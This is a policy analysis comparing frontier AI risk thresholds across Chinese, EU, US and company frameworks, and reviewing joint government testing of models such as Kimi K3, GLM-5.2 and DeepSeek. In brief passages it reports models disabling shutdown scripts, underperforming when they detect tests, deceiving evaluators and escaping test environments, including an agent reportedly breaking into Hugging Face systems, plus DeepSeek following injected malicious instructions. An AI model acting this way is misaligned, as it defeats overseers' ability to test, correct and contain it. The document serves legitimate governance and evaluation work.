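Version 2.0 also set out how to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes five risk levels. The level depends on the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Only the system's intelligence is close to a capability threshold. The same language model could receive a low grade in a small firm's translation tool and a much higher one in software that helps run a power grid. EU risk tiers, by contrast, depend mainly on what the model can do.

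TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, keeps the three dimensions and has an appendix on grading. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. It is more specific than most official texts about models that act against their users' wishes, and warns that a model may acquire permissions and resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

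The committee also warns that AI may be starting to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and it wants research on common norms for catastrophic risks. New sections cover AI agents and robots. The listed safety risks include "individual countries" using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off AI supplies, an entry that would be hard to match with an American risk list.

Version 3.0 provides for measures that match the level of risk, but it does not give foreign testers a ready-made method. An official from a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration acknowledged gaps in routine testing for contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and in routine testing of how strong safeguards are, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio. A researcher at a state institute described an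 assessment system that combines companies' own evaluations, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A foreign laboratory could conceivably serve as a third party, but only if Chinese regulators accepted it.

In January 2026, TC260 also published for comment the general part of a more practical guide to using AI applications securely. Public agencies, banks and companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei helped write it (姚, 郝 and colleagues, 2026, in *网络安全标准实践指南*). Like the grading system, the guide concentrates on applications. It can help a hospital or bank manage an AI system, but it does not cover when a developer should withhold a frontier model.

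### Is it only about political content?

China's official AI framework covers risks beyond political content, contrary to a common claim about Chinese AI rules. Version 3.0 covers automated cyberattacks, uncontrolled agents and models that resist human instructions, and version 2.0 included weapons.

The claim is closer to the truth for the rules companies must meet before offering generative AI services to the public. TC260's 2024 security requirements list 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, individuals' rights, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medicine. A company tests its service on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

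Even these requirements extend beyond politics, but they measure the answers a service gives to users, not how much a model would help an attacker. A foreign regulator would therefore learn little about biological or cyber risk from a pass. Sheehan and Singer describe the Communist Party's focus on "information content" as unwavering, with concern about catastrophic risks existing alongside it. China's firmest controls are on content, and its most detailed treatment of catastrophic risk is in voluntary documents.

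### Is the research framework government policy?

The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework does not represent the Chinese government's position. It does not bind ministries or companies, so a red-zone rating would not oblige a Chinese regulator to stop a release. TC260's five levels also do not correspond to the framework's three zones.

The two frameworks nevertheless come from closely connected groups. Wang Yingchun explained the official framework on a regulator's website while working at the laboratory, and the laboratory's affiliate, the Shanghai AI Innovation Center, helped draft TC260's practice guide. The companion framework in turn cites TC260's work on open-source models. Ideas can therefore move from research into official guidance, as may have happened with loss of control. This makes the research framework useful evidence of what Chinese experts would support, though not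 of what the state has agreed to.

The same caution applies to the World Internet Conference report. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, but the report states that it does not represent the position of any institution or country. It recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed amount of training computation, so it has no equivalent of the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

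*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, attributes version 3.0 of the framework to "the Chinese government", although TC260 published it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview carried by the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies. Companies might therefore follow it much as they would a rule.

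### Who could speak for China

The Cyberspace Administration has the strongest position in domestic regulation because it oversees public generative AI services with other agencies and guides TC260's framework. It could direct regulators to consider foreign test data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises much of the industry and can draw on CAICT's technical staff. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs would normally lead negotiations on an international agreement, but it would need the other two agencies to implement an agreement on testing.

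State bodies are also building more capacity to test models. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that the authorities had begun work on a safety benchmark for AI models that addresses problems including data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). A benchmark confined to such problems would be of limited use to a foreign government worried about weapons or loss of control.

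China has presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Launched in February 2025, it links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The Carnegie Endowment judged in mid-2025 that the association served mainly to represent China in international discussions and did not appear to be built to test models. By late 2026 it still did not seem to have published its own evaluations. Its members and other Chinese institutes publish evaluations under their own names. Several of them contributed to the World Internet Conference report, but the association did not appear among the contributors.

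Version 3.0 points to another possible channel, the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China proposed in 2025. TC260 wants to use it to coordinate governance rules and technical standards between countries. China could negotiate common definitions there.

AISI or CAISI could find a technical partner in China more easily than an official one. Shanghai AI Lab already has test methods, results for American models and experience with British software. But test results would affect whether a model may be released in China only if the Cyberspace Administration or another authority agreed to use them. No Chinese authority has published a capability threshold that a foreign tester could use to judge which results matter.

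## Comparing the definitions line by line

Frontier AI frameworks largely agree on procedure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine of them: six US state bills, the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, and assess and reduce their models' risks. The frameworks differ on which models and harms these duties cover, so two developers can follow almost the same steps and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

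### Building the crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches each element of one framework with its counterpart in another. A crosswalk for thresholds needs eight fields: the hazard, the actor the model helps, the capability, the baseline for uplift, the severity of the harm, whether evaluators count safeguards, who sets the threshold, and what happens when a model crosses it.

For each hazard, the drafter copies each framework's exact wording into the fields, along with the framework's date and version. Where a framework has no relevant wording, the drafter writes "none", because a guess would look like agreement. Company policies get their own columns, since a threshold that OpenAI chose is not part of the Seoul text. The table below uses NIST's second draft on misuse and the framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. It condenses all hazards into one column per framework, but a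 negotiator would need a separate table for each hazard.

| Field | Seoul commitments | EU code | NIST second draft | SB 53 | Chinese research framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "Severe risks", with no list | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, manipulation, and others the developer finds | Misuse for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or abusive images | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight, evading control | Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, loss of control |
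| Actor helped | None | "Malicious actors" of any skill | Varies with the threat profile | Anyone | Varies with the scenario |
| Capability | The company's choice | Measurable tiers of the developer's choice | Tasks in an attack that the model makes easier | Expert-level help for weapons; otherwise the developer's thresholds | Bottleneck capabilities |
| Baseline | None | None | Tools attackers already have, including AI models | Public sources other than foundation models | For open weights, existing tools and closed models |
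| Severity | "Severe" | Significant impact on the EU market, able to spread at scale | The developer's estimate | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | An unacceptable outcome, in words |
| Safeguards | Residual risk decides | Risk with and without them | Full ability first, then residual risk | The developer's choice | Depends on the form of release |
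| Who sets the line | The company, with outside input | The developer, under AI Office supervision | The developer | The legislature for severity, the developer for capability | Researchers propose it, developers apply it |
| Consequence | Safeguards or no release, by promise | Safeguards, restriction or recall, with legal backing | Safeguards that match the capability, voluntarily | The developer follows its own framework or faces penalties | Routine release, controlled release or suspension, voluntarily |

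The actor field is one of the vaguest. Help for a novice and help for a trained biologist need different tests, but the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) refers only to "malicious actors" when it defines weapons risks. It is much more exact about people who might try to steal a model. One type of attacker that developers must guard against is described as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. A drafter could specify the participants in a weapons study the same way, by skill, time and budget.

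California's SB 53 is the only one of the five with figures for severity. For comparison, Britain's National Risk Register, which was not written for AI, classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An attack that killed 200 people would meet California's definition but not the British one.

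A line-by-line comparison can easily pair definitions that serve different purposes. CSIS compares the casualty figures in American definitions of catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a "serious incident", which can be a single death, and concludes that the EU covers a broader set of harms. But the EU definition determines what developers must report after something has gone wrong, whereas they assess catastrophic risks beforehand. The proper counterpart to the EU's serious incident is SB 53's critical safety incident.

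Even the two texts from Seoul differ in the safeguards field. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit wanted to define capabilities that could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations", while the companies promised to decide on the basis of residual risk. If the ministers had produced a threshold, companies could not have used it directly as a rule for release.

### Where the lists overlap

Four of the five frameworks list their hazards, and all four include biological and chemical weapons and some form of cyber offence. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Three of the four include loss of control. NIST's draft leaves it out because the draft deals only with deliberate misuse. The Chinese research framework has no red line for nuclear or radiological weapons, so not all four cover the full CBRN range.

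The categories in the International AI Safety Report provide a neutral check because they don't come from any of the five frameworks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University summarizes them as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced AI systems, and systemic risks, and recommends them for talks between the United States and China. The comparison below sorts the hazards into these groups, using the Seoul ministers' list because the companies' text has none.

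| Framework | Misuse | Malfunction | Systemic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministers' statement | Chemical and biological weapons | Evading human oversight | None among its severe risks |
| EU code | CBRN attacks, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control | Others the developer must look for, such as concentration of power |
| NIST second draft | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, abusive images | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |
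| SB 53 | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks and crimes without oversight, evading control | None |
| Chinese research framework | Cyber, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation | Accidents, loss of control | For example, several AI agents colluding |

"Systemic" risk has different meanings in EU law, the Chinese research framework and the international report. EU law includes weapons risks, while Xiao's examples under the international report's heading are children's safety, employment and education. Matching the rows by name would therefore pair bioweapons with job losses.

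The definitions would classify the same incident differently. Xiao mentions an OpenAI agent that, during testing, reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is a malfunction in the international taxonomy, while the EU code and the Chinese research framework would class it as loss of control. It falls outside NIST's draft if nobody misused the model. It resembles the conduct that SB 53 describes, but an escape that harmed nobody would be far below the statute's thresholds for a catastrophe.

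The taxonomy also has gaps. Xiao's definition of misuse excludes hacking by governments, although a developer using NIST's draft might write a threat profile for a foreign state. SB 53's unsupervised cyberattacks could fit either of the first two columns, depending on whether a person told the model to start the attack.

### Manipulation, research automation, accidents and content

The EU code and the Chinese research framework both cover large-scale manipulation, while NIST's draft and SB 53 do not. The Seoul ministers mentioned manipulation only as one way a model might escape oversight. Even a well-tested European finding that a model is dangerously persuasive would have no obvious place in either American text.

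Some company policies, including OpenAI's, classify automated AI research as a separate hazard. The EU code lists it as a possible source of systemic risk, and the code's definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models on their own. SB 53 and NIST's draft have no equivalent. Shanghai AI Lab has a category with a similar name, but it concerns hidden objectives.

A well-meaning student might follow a model's advice and release a pathogen by mistake. The EU code covers this case because its definition of CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks. Accidents are also one of the main groups in the Chinese research framework. NIST's draft excludes the case because the student intended no harm. SB 53's definition does not mention intent, so it might cover the case if the advice was expert-level and more than 50 people fell seriously ill.

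Content is the hardest category to match. China's official requirements for public AI services start with political content and social stability, which have no counterpart in NIST's draft or SB 53. Under the EU code, developers should consider illegal, hateful or false content when they look for further risks, but the code does not protect a state's political values. NIST's draft includes child sexual abuse material, which the EU code also mentions. A negotiator could seek agreement on that material separately from political speech.

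### What Chinese and American documents share

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, made the most systematic comparison of the two countries' texts. In April 2024, they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

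Among the risks, they found strong overlap only on poor reliability and users' lack of information about AI systems. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, the category closest to frontier thresholds, and on robustness, bias, explainability and cybersecurity. It was weak on privacy. Among the policies, overlap was moderate on model evaluations and weak on risk assessments and disclosure of information. The two countries agreed most about ordinary product quality, which matters less for deciding whether to release a frontier model.

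Within dangerous capabilities, Siddiqui and colleagues judged the overlap on CBRN weapons to be quite strong, although Chinese documents mentioned them less often. They also found that the two sides understood the danger differently. CAICT, the Chinese research institute, tested models for hazardous chemicals under content security, grouping them with other illegal content such as gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order addressed how much more a model would help someone make a weapon than the internet would.

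These approaches lead to different measurements. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about hazardous chemicals. It would score 95% on a content test, but an uplift study with the refusals removed might find that it greatly helps novices. A crosswalk with only a hazard field would match the two results on chemical weapons. Adding fields for capability, baseline and safeguards would show that neither result can replace the other.

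The comparison is already dated, because much of its American evidence came from Biden's rescinded order and its Chinese documents predate both the research framework and the later versions of the official one. Siddiqui and colleagues found widespread concern about persuasion in American documents and little in Chinese ones, but in the crosswalk above, the Chinese framework covers manipulation and the two American texts do not. The grades also rest on judgment. Two authors graded each overlap separately and settled disagreements by discussion, and the team did not formally measure how consistently it had coded the passages.

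### One result under five frameworks

Suppose evaluators ask novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that uses some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. With internet search, 20% succeed. With the new model, after its refusals are removed, 45% succeed. The uplift is 25 percentage points, or a factor of 2.25.

A threshold has to specify whether it measures a rise in percentage points or as a multiple of the starting figure. The invented result rose by 25 points, to 2.25 times its starting figure. A rise from 2% to 4.5% is the same multiple but only 2.5 points, while a rise from 2% to 27% is also 25 points but 13.5 times the starting figure. The invented result would exceed one government's limit of 20 points but not another's limit of three times the starting figure.

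This result alone is not enough to reach a conclusion under any of the five frameworks. The last column of the table adds a second finding, that novices using AI models already on the market succeed 40% of the time.

| Framework | What the first result settles | What a verdict still needs | Effect of the 40% finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Whether the model has crossed the company's line, if that line is a score on such a test | The company's threshold and its view of residual risk | Depends on the company's baseline |
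| EU code | Whether the model has reached a tier, if the tier uses the same measure | Estimates of probability and severity, and a safety margin | Depends on the developer's tier |
| NIST second draft | Little, because the baseline leaves out existing AI models | The 40% finding, estimates of likelihood and severity, and the developer's risk tolerance | The uplift that counts falls to 5 points |
| SB 53 | That the model adds to what novices can do with internet search | Whether the help is expert-level, and whether the risk of a catastrophe is "material" | None |
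| Chinese research framework | That the model may have an enabling capability | A threat source, a deployment environment and a judgment about the outcome | For open weights, the added risk shrinks |

The Seoul commitments can produce the quickest answer. If a company has set its line at a 40% success rate for novices, the model has crossed it, and the company can go ahead only if safeguards reduce the risk enough. If the line is "meaningful" help, its staff must first decide whether 25 points is meaningful. Stelling and colleagues found that such vague commitments make companies' decisions hard to predict.

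The EU code (Samwald et al.) also requires the developer to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The developer may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position on a risk matrix or a range of numbers. Two developers with the same 25-point result could therefore send the AI Office estimates that officials cannot directly compare.

The estimates can matter more than the test. Suppose ten groups of novices attempt an attack each year, and a group that completes the laboratory work has a 1% chance of completing all the remaining steps, such as obtaining materials. If the study's success rates carry over to real attacks, novices with internet search would succeed about once every 50 years (10 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.02 attacks a year), and novices with the model about once every 22 years (10 × 0.45 × 0.01 = 0.045). If each attack killed 1,000 people, the model would add 25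 expected deaths a year.

The ratio is still 2.25, but the rise in each group's chance of completing an attack is only a quarter of a percentage point. If there were 100 attempts a year instead of ten, the model would add 250 expected deaths. Two governments could accept the same laboratory data and still have estimates of added deaths that differ by a factor of ten, because their intelligence services disagreed about the number of attackers.

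Under NIST's draft, the baseline is the 40% that novices already achieve using existing models, so the new model adds 5 expected deaths a year instead of 25. The draft still leaves each developer to decide whether that added risk is tolerable.

Under SB 53, help available from rival models does not reduce the 25-point uplift. An attack that killed 1,000 people would exceed the statute's threshold of 50, but the statute doesn't specify how probable an attack must be for the risk to be material. Evaluators would also need to record whether the search engine showed AI-written answers. If it did, the internet-search group had some help from a foundation model, and the study would not measure uplift over the sources that count under SB 53, which are sources other than foundation models.

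Evaluators using the Chinese research framework would probably put the model in the yellow zone, and the developer would then have to control how it deployed the model. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that zone for most models it tested for biological and chemical risks, and a 25-point uplift would make ruling it out harder. This reasoning depends on who bears the burden of proof, which the eight fields don't capture. An evaluator who must rule out danger will reach the yellow zone on weaker evidence than one who must demonstrate danger, so a drafter should record the burden of proof beside the threshold.

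### How far industry has agreed

American developers have agreed on some of what the Seoul text leaves open. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. It found slight variations on a single threshold: whether a model helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats significantly more than other available resources do.

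This gives the six companies much the same hazard, actor and capability. The Forum also lists five abilities that would be strong signs that a model has reached the threshold:

- reasoning about biological threats at an expert level
- helping to acquire materials and equipment
- helping to design a weapon, for example by correcting laboratory protocols
- helping to release it
- carrying out biological research autonomously

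The hypothetical study measures at most part of the third. A novice with excellent instructions may still lack a laboratory or dangerous materials. The Forum advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence and to use the threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards.

The companies have not agreed on what "significantly" means, and the Forum acknowledges that this makes safety results harder to compare. "Other available resources" is just as ambiguous. According to the Forum's two papers, Anthropic's first assessment compared the model with online resources from 2023, and OpenAI's threshold used tools from 2021 as the baseline. Microsoft counted currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Meta also counted other frontier models. In the invented example, if novices using the older resources would also succeed 20% of the time, the uplift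 is 25 points under Anthropic's and OpenAI's fixed baselines but could be as low as 5 under Microsoft's and Meta's.

Some companies could also change their safeguards in response to competitors. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Under Google's framework, the company's adoption of certain measures might depend on whether others adopted them. A foreign government that recognized either company's threshold would therefore need to know what that company's competitors were doing. Several of these policies have changed since 2025.

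In its paper on risk taxonomy, the Frontier Model Forum found emerging agreement on three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. Manipulation is not among them. Each member covered at least two of the three. Autonomous behaviour includes both loss of control and the automation of AI research, which a crosswalk should list separately.

The same paper describes two types of threshold that companies use in sequence. The first identifies a capability that could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The second determines whether the company may deploy the model, or train it further, once it has added those safeguards. The tiers in the EU code resemble the first type. The code's decision on acceptable risk and the companies' promise at Seoul to keep residual risk below a threshold resemble the second. A drafter who equated a company's capability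 threshold with Seoul's "intolerable" risk would wrongly treat the need for more safeguards as a reason to stop.

All six companies are American, so their agreement does not extend to China or to Mistral, which had no published framework. Testers in different countries could still start from it by adopting the common description of novices and biological threats, then negotiating the baseline separately.

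### Can one number replace the definitions?

A single measure of a model's general ability would avoid most of this line-by-line comparison. The simplest candidate is training compute. Schuett and colleagues report that some experts valued compute thresholds because outsiders can verify them, while others warned that developers can game them.

Even governments that count computation set different thresholds. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between that and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws had led the White House to consider government review before release. Epoch AI may have had too little information to estimate the computation behind Mythos. If so,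 outsiders could not have applied the thresholds to one of the models that worried governments most.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a more direct measure of ability than computation. Governments could in principle agree on a perplexity limit that a company may cross only after showing that its safeguards are adequate.

To calculate perplexity, evaluators give the model a text and record the probability it assigned to each actual next word (or part of a word). They multiply these probabilities, take the nth root, where n is the number of words, and divide one by the result. If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

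Perplexity has practical advantages for an international agreement. Evaluators need no dangerous material or human volunteers, and laboratories in different countries could run the same calculation on the same text. The laboratories would have to agree on the text, keep it out of training data, and adjust for models that split text into tokens differently.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work. This can make the model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became more dangerous.

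The crosswalk also shows that neither perplexity nor computation specifies a hazard, an actor, a baseline or a severity. Suppose two models have the same perplexity on general text, but one developer removed hazardous biology from the training data. Novices might succeed 45% of the time with the unfiltered model and 22% with the filtered one, yet both models would fall on the same side of a perplexity limit.

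Either number could still serve as a first filter if governments agreed that falling below it did not exempt a model from testing. They would need other evidence to identify a smaller or more specialized model with a dangerous skill. After selecting a model, they would still have to choose whether to compare it with internet search or with the previous year's AI.

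## Testing the same model together: methods and results so far

Two laboratories can apply the same threshold to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose two governments agree that a model needs stronger safeguards once it completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One laboratory reports 46% and the other 58%. The gap might be due to chance or to a difference in how the laboratories ran the test. Using more tasks would reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of differences in method.

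### Why two testers disagree

Sampling error is the easier part to calculate. If a model would complete a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, and a laboratory picks n of them at random, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 tasks and 2 with 625. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true success rate, so a score of 50% on 100 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 60%.

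If the model's true rate is 55%, two laboratories that each draw their own 100 tasks would get results on opposite sides of the 50% line roughly one time in four. With 625 tasks each, they would do so about one time in 80.

Differences in how two laboratories elicit a model's capabilities can change its score by more than either laboratory's standard error, and adding tasks to the test doesn't reduce this gap. If one laboratory lets the model use more compute and this raises the score by 12 points, testing 10,000 tasks would make both scores more precise without removing the difference between them.

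The number of attempts matters most on hard tasks. British and American testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ten attempts at an attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded once (UK AISI / CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 has therefore crossed a threshold that requires a single success, but not one that requires success in most attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a laboratory that makes three attempts has a 27% chance of seeing at least one success, and one that makes ten has a 65% chance.

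Other testing choices can change the result just as much. The table draws on the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model.

| What differs | Model | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | GLM-5.2 | Mathematics scores with the developer's prompt | 5–10% lower without it |
| Grading | Kimi K3 | 32% when partial progress on an attack counts | 0 of 41 when only full control counts |
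| Choice of tasks | GPT-5.5 | 70.5% on hacking puzzles | 40.7% on building attacks from known flaws |
| Wording of the request | GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious questions | Refused none of 10 attack-building tasks |
| Language | Kimi K2 Thinking | Matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese | 7% in English |

The prompt in the first row asked the model only for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence score, and gave no mathematical help. The grading example comes from ExploitBench, a public test that gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 earned credit for earlier stages but never reached the last. If one government set its threshold at a total score of 25% and another set it at a single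 attack that reached the last stage, they would reach different conclusions about Kimi K3 from the same results.

A model's score on the same test can also differ between reports. On 8 July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Fifteen days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported a score of 24%. Neither publication explains the change. Both scores would be well below a 50% threshold, but only the second would exceed a threshold of 22%.

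### The international network's exercises

Several governments have been working together on these problems since November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. China is not one of its ten members, which UK AISI (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

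The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint exercise, a pilot, in November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on whether it kept to the facts in a supplied text, and on its performance in several languages. None of these tests measured a dangerous capability, so the pilot was a low-risk way to find out whether the institutes could run a test together.

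The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025). The participants used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and intellectual property, and had both people and a language model grade the answers.

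Both the models' safeguards and the automated grader worked better in some languages than in others. A laboratory that relied on automated grading could therefore mistake a weak grader for a weak safeguard. The participants concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for human graders and more checks on the prompts given to automated graders.

In the third exercise, which the network published in July 2025, the same nine members tested agents, meaning AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom led on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office, a regulator with power to enforce EU law, was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity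 tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models. They examined settings such as the number of attempts and the randomness of the model's answers, and read the agents' step-by-step records as well as the final scores. The records matter because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as a broken tool. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on “Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains”* states that the aim is to start building a common approach to multilingual safety testing at scale.

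The United States helped lead the pilot but is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. It remained active in the network, and in December 2025 CAISI hosted members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations. According to CAISI (2026), the preliminary consensus resembled much of CAISI's own draft guidance. CAISI also said it would keep advocating for US interests in the network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as refocused on the science behind testing.

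None of the three exercises required the members to decide whether a model was safe to release. This let them work together without agreeing on a threshold, but it also means the exercises are no evidence that they would accept each other's results when a release depended on them.

### British and American joint tests

In late 2024, the British and American institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results that November and December. They tested both models on biology, cyber and software development, and also tested the Anthropic model's safeguards. Each institute largely ran its own tests, which complemented the other's. This let them test more than one institute could have alone, but it could not show whether both would get the same score on the same test.

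Both institutes have since changed their names and priorities, and access to models now depends on agreements between each institute and each company. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with American developers also cover tests after release and let the developers supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These agreements give CAISI access to models but do not oblige it to share the results with AISI.

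A more recent joint test covered a Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026 with plans to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of its hacking ability on 23 July. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name. The American models achieved full control on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

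The simulated company network, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Of the two best models the institutes had previously tested, one completed the full attack in six of ten attempts and the other in seven. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems.

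The institutes called their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The two institutes published one joint set of figures, so readers cannot tell how closely separate runs would have matched.

A model with a lower score could still pose the greater risk. The institutes turned off the closed American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A model that scores 32% and cooperates with such requests could help an ordinary criminal more than one that scores 76% in testing but whose public version refuses them.

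### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested several other Chinese models without a foreign partner. In September 2025, it compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert it from the user's task, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to politically sensitive questions as the American models did.

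The evaluation covered price and popularity as well as security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that it showed "American AI dominates". His statement gives Chinese readers a reason to suspect the choice of tests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

The later evaluations explain their methods in more detail. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school examinations, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

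CAISI then converted ability into points, where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the Chinese model about eight months behind the American frontier.

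DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so a fault in CAISI's set-up is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Most of it seems to come from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI committed to its list before seeing results and included private tasks, which DeepSeek could not have trained on but also cannot check.

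The single lag figure also depends on how testers weight the domains. CAISI weighted its five domains equally, so mathematics counted as much as cyber. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored within three points of each other in mathematics, but in cyber DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. A government concerned only with cyberattacks would calculate a different lag from the same data.

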